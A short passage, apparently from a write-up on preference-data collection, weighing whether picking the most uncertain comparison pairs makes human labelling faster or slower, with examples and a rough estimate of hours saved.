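Choosing uncertain pairs could make labelling easier or harder for people. It avoids pairs such as "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which give a person no reason to prefer either. But in another example, the most uncertain pair was two long explanations of an executive order that gave different reasoning for the same conclusion, while the least uncertain pair was two nearly identical sentences. If uncertain pairs took twice as long to judge, a tenfold saving in labels would become a fivefold saving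 in hours.
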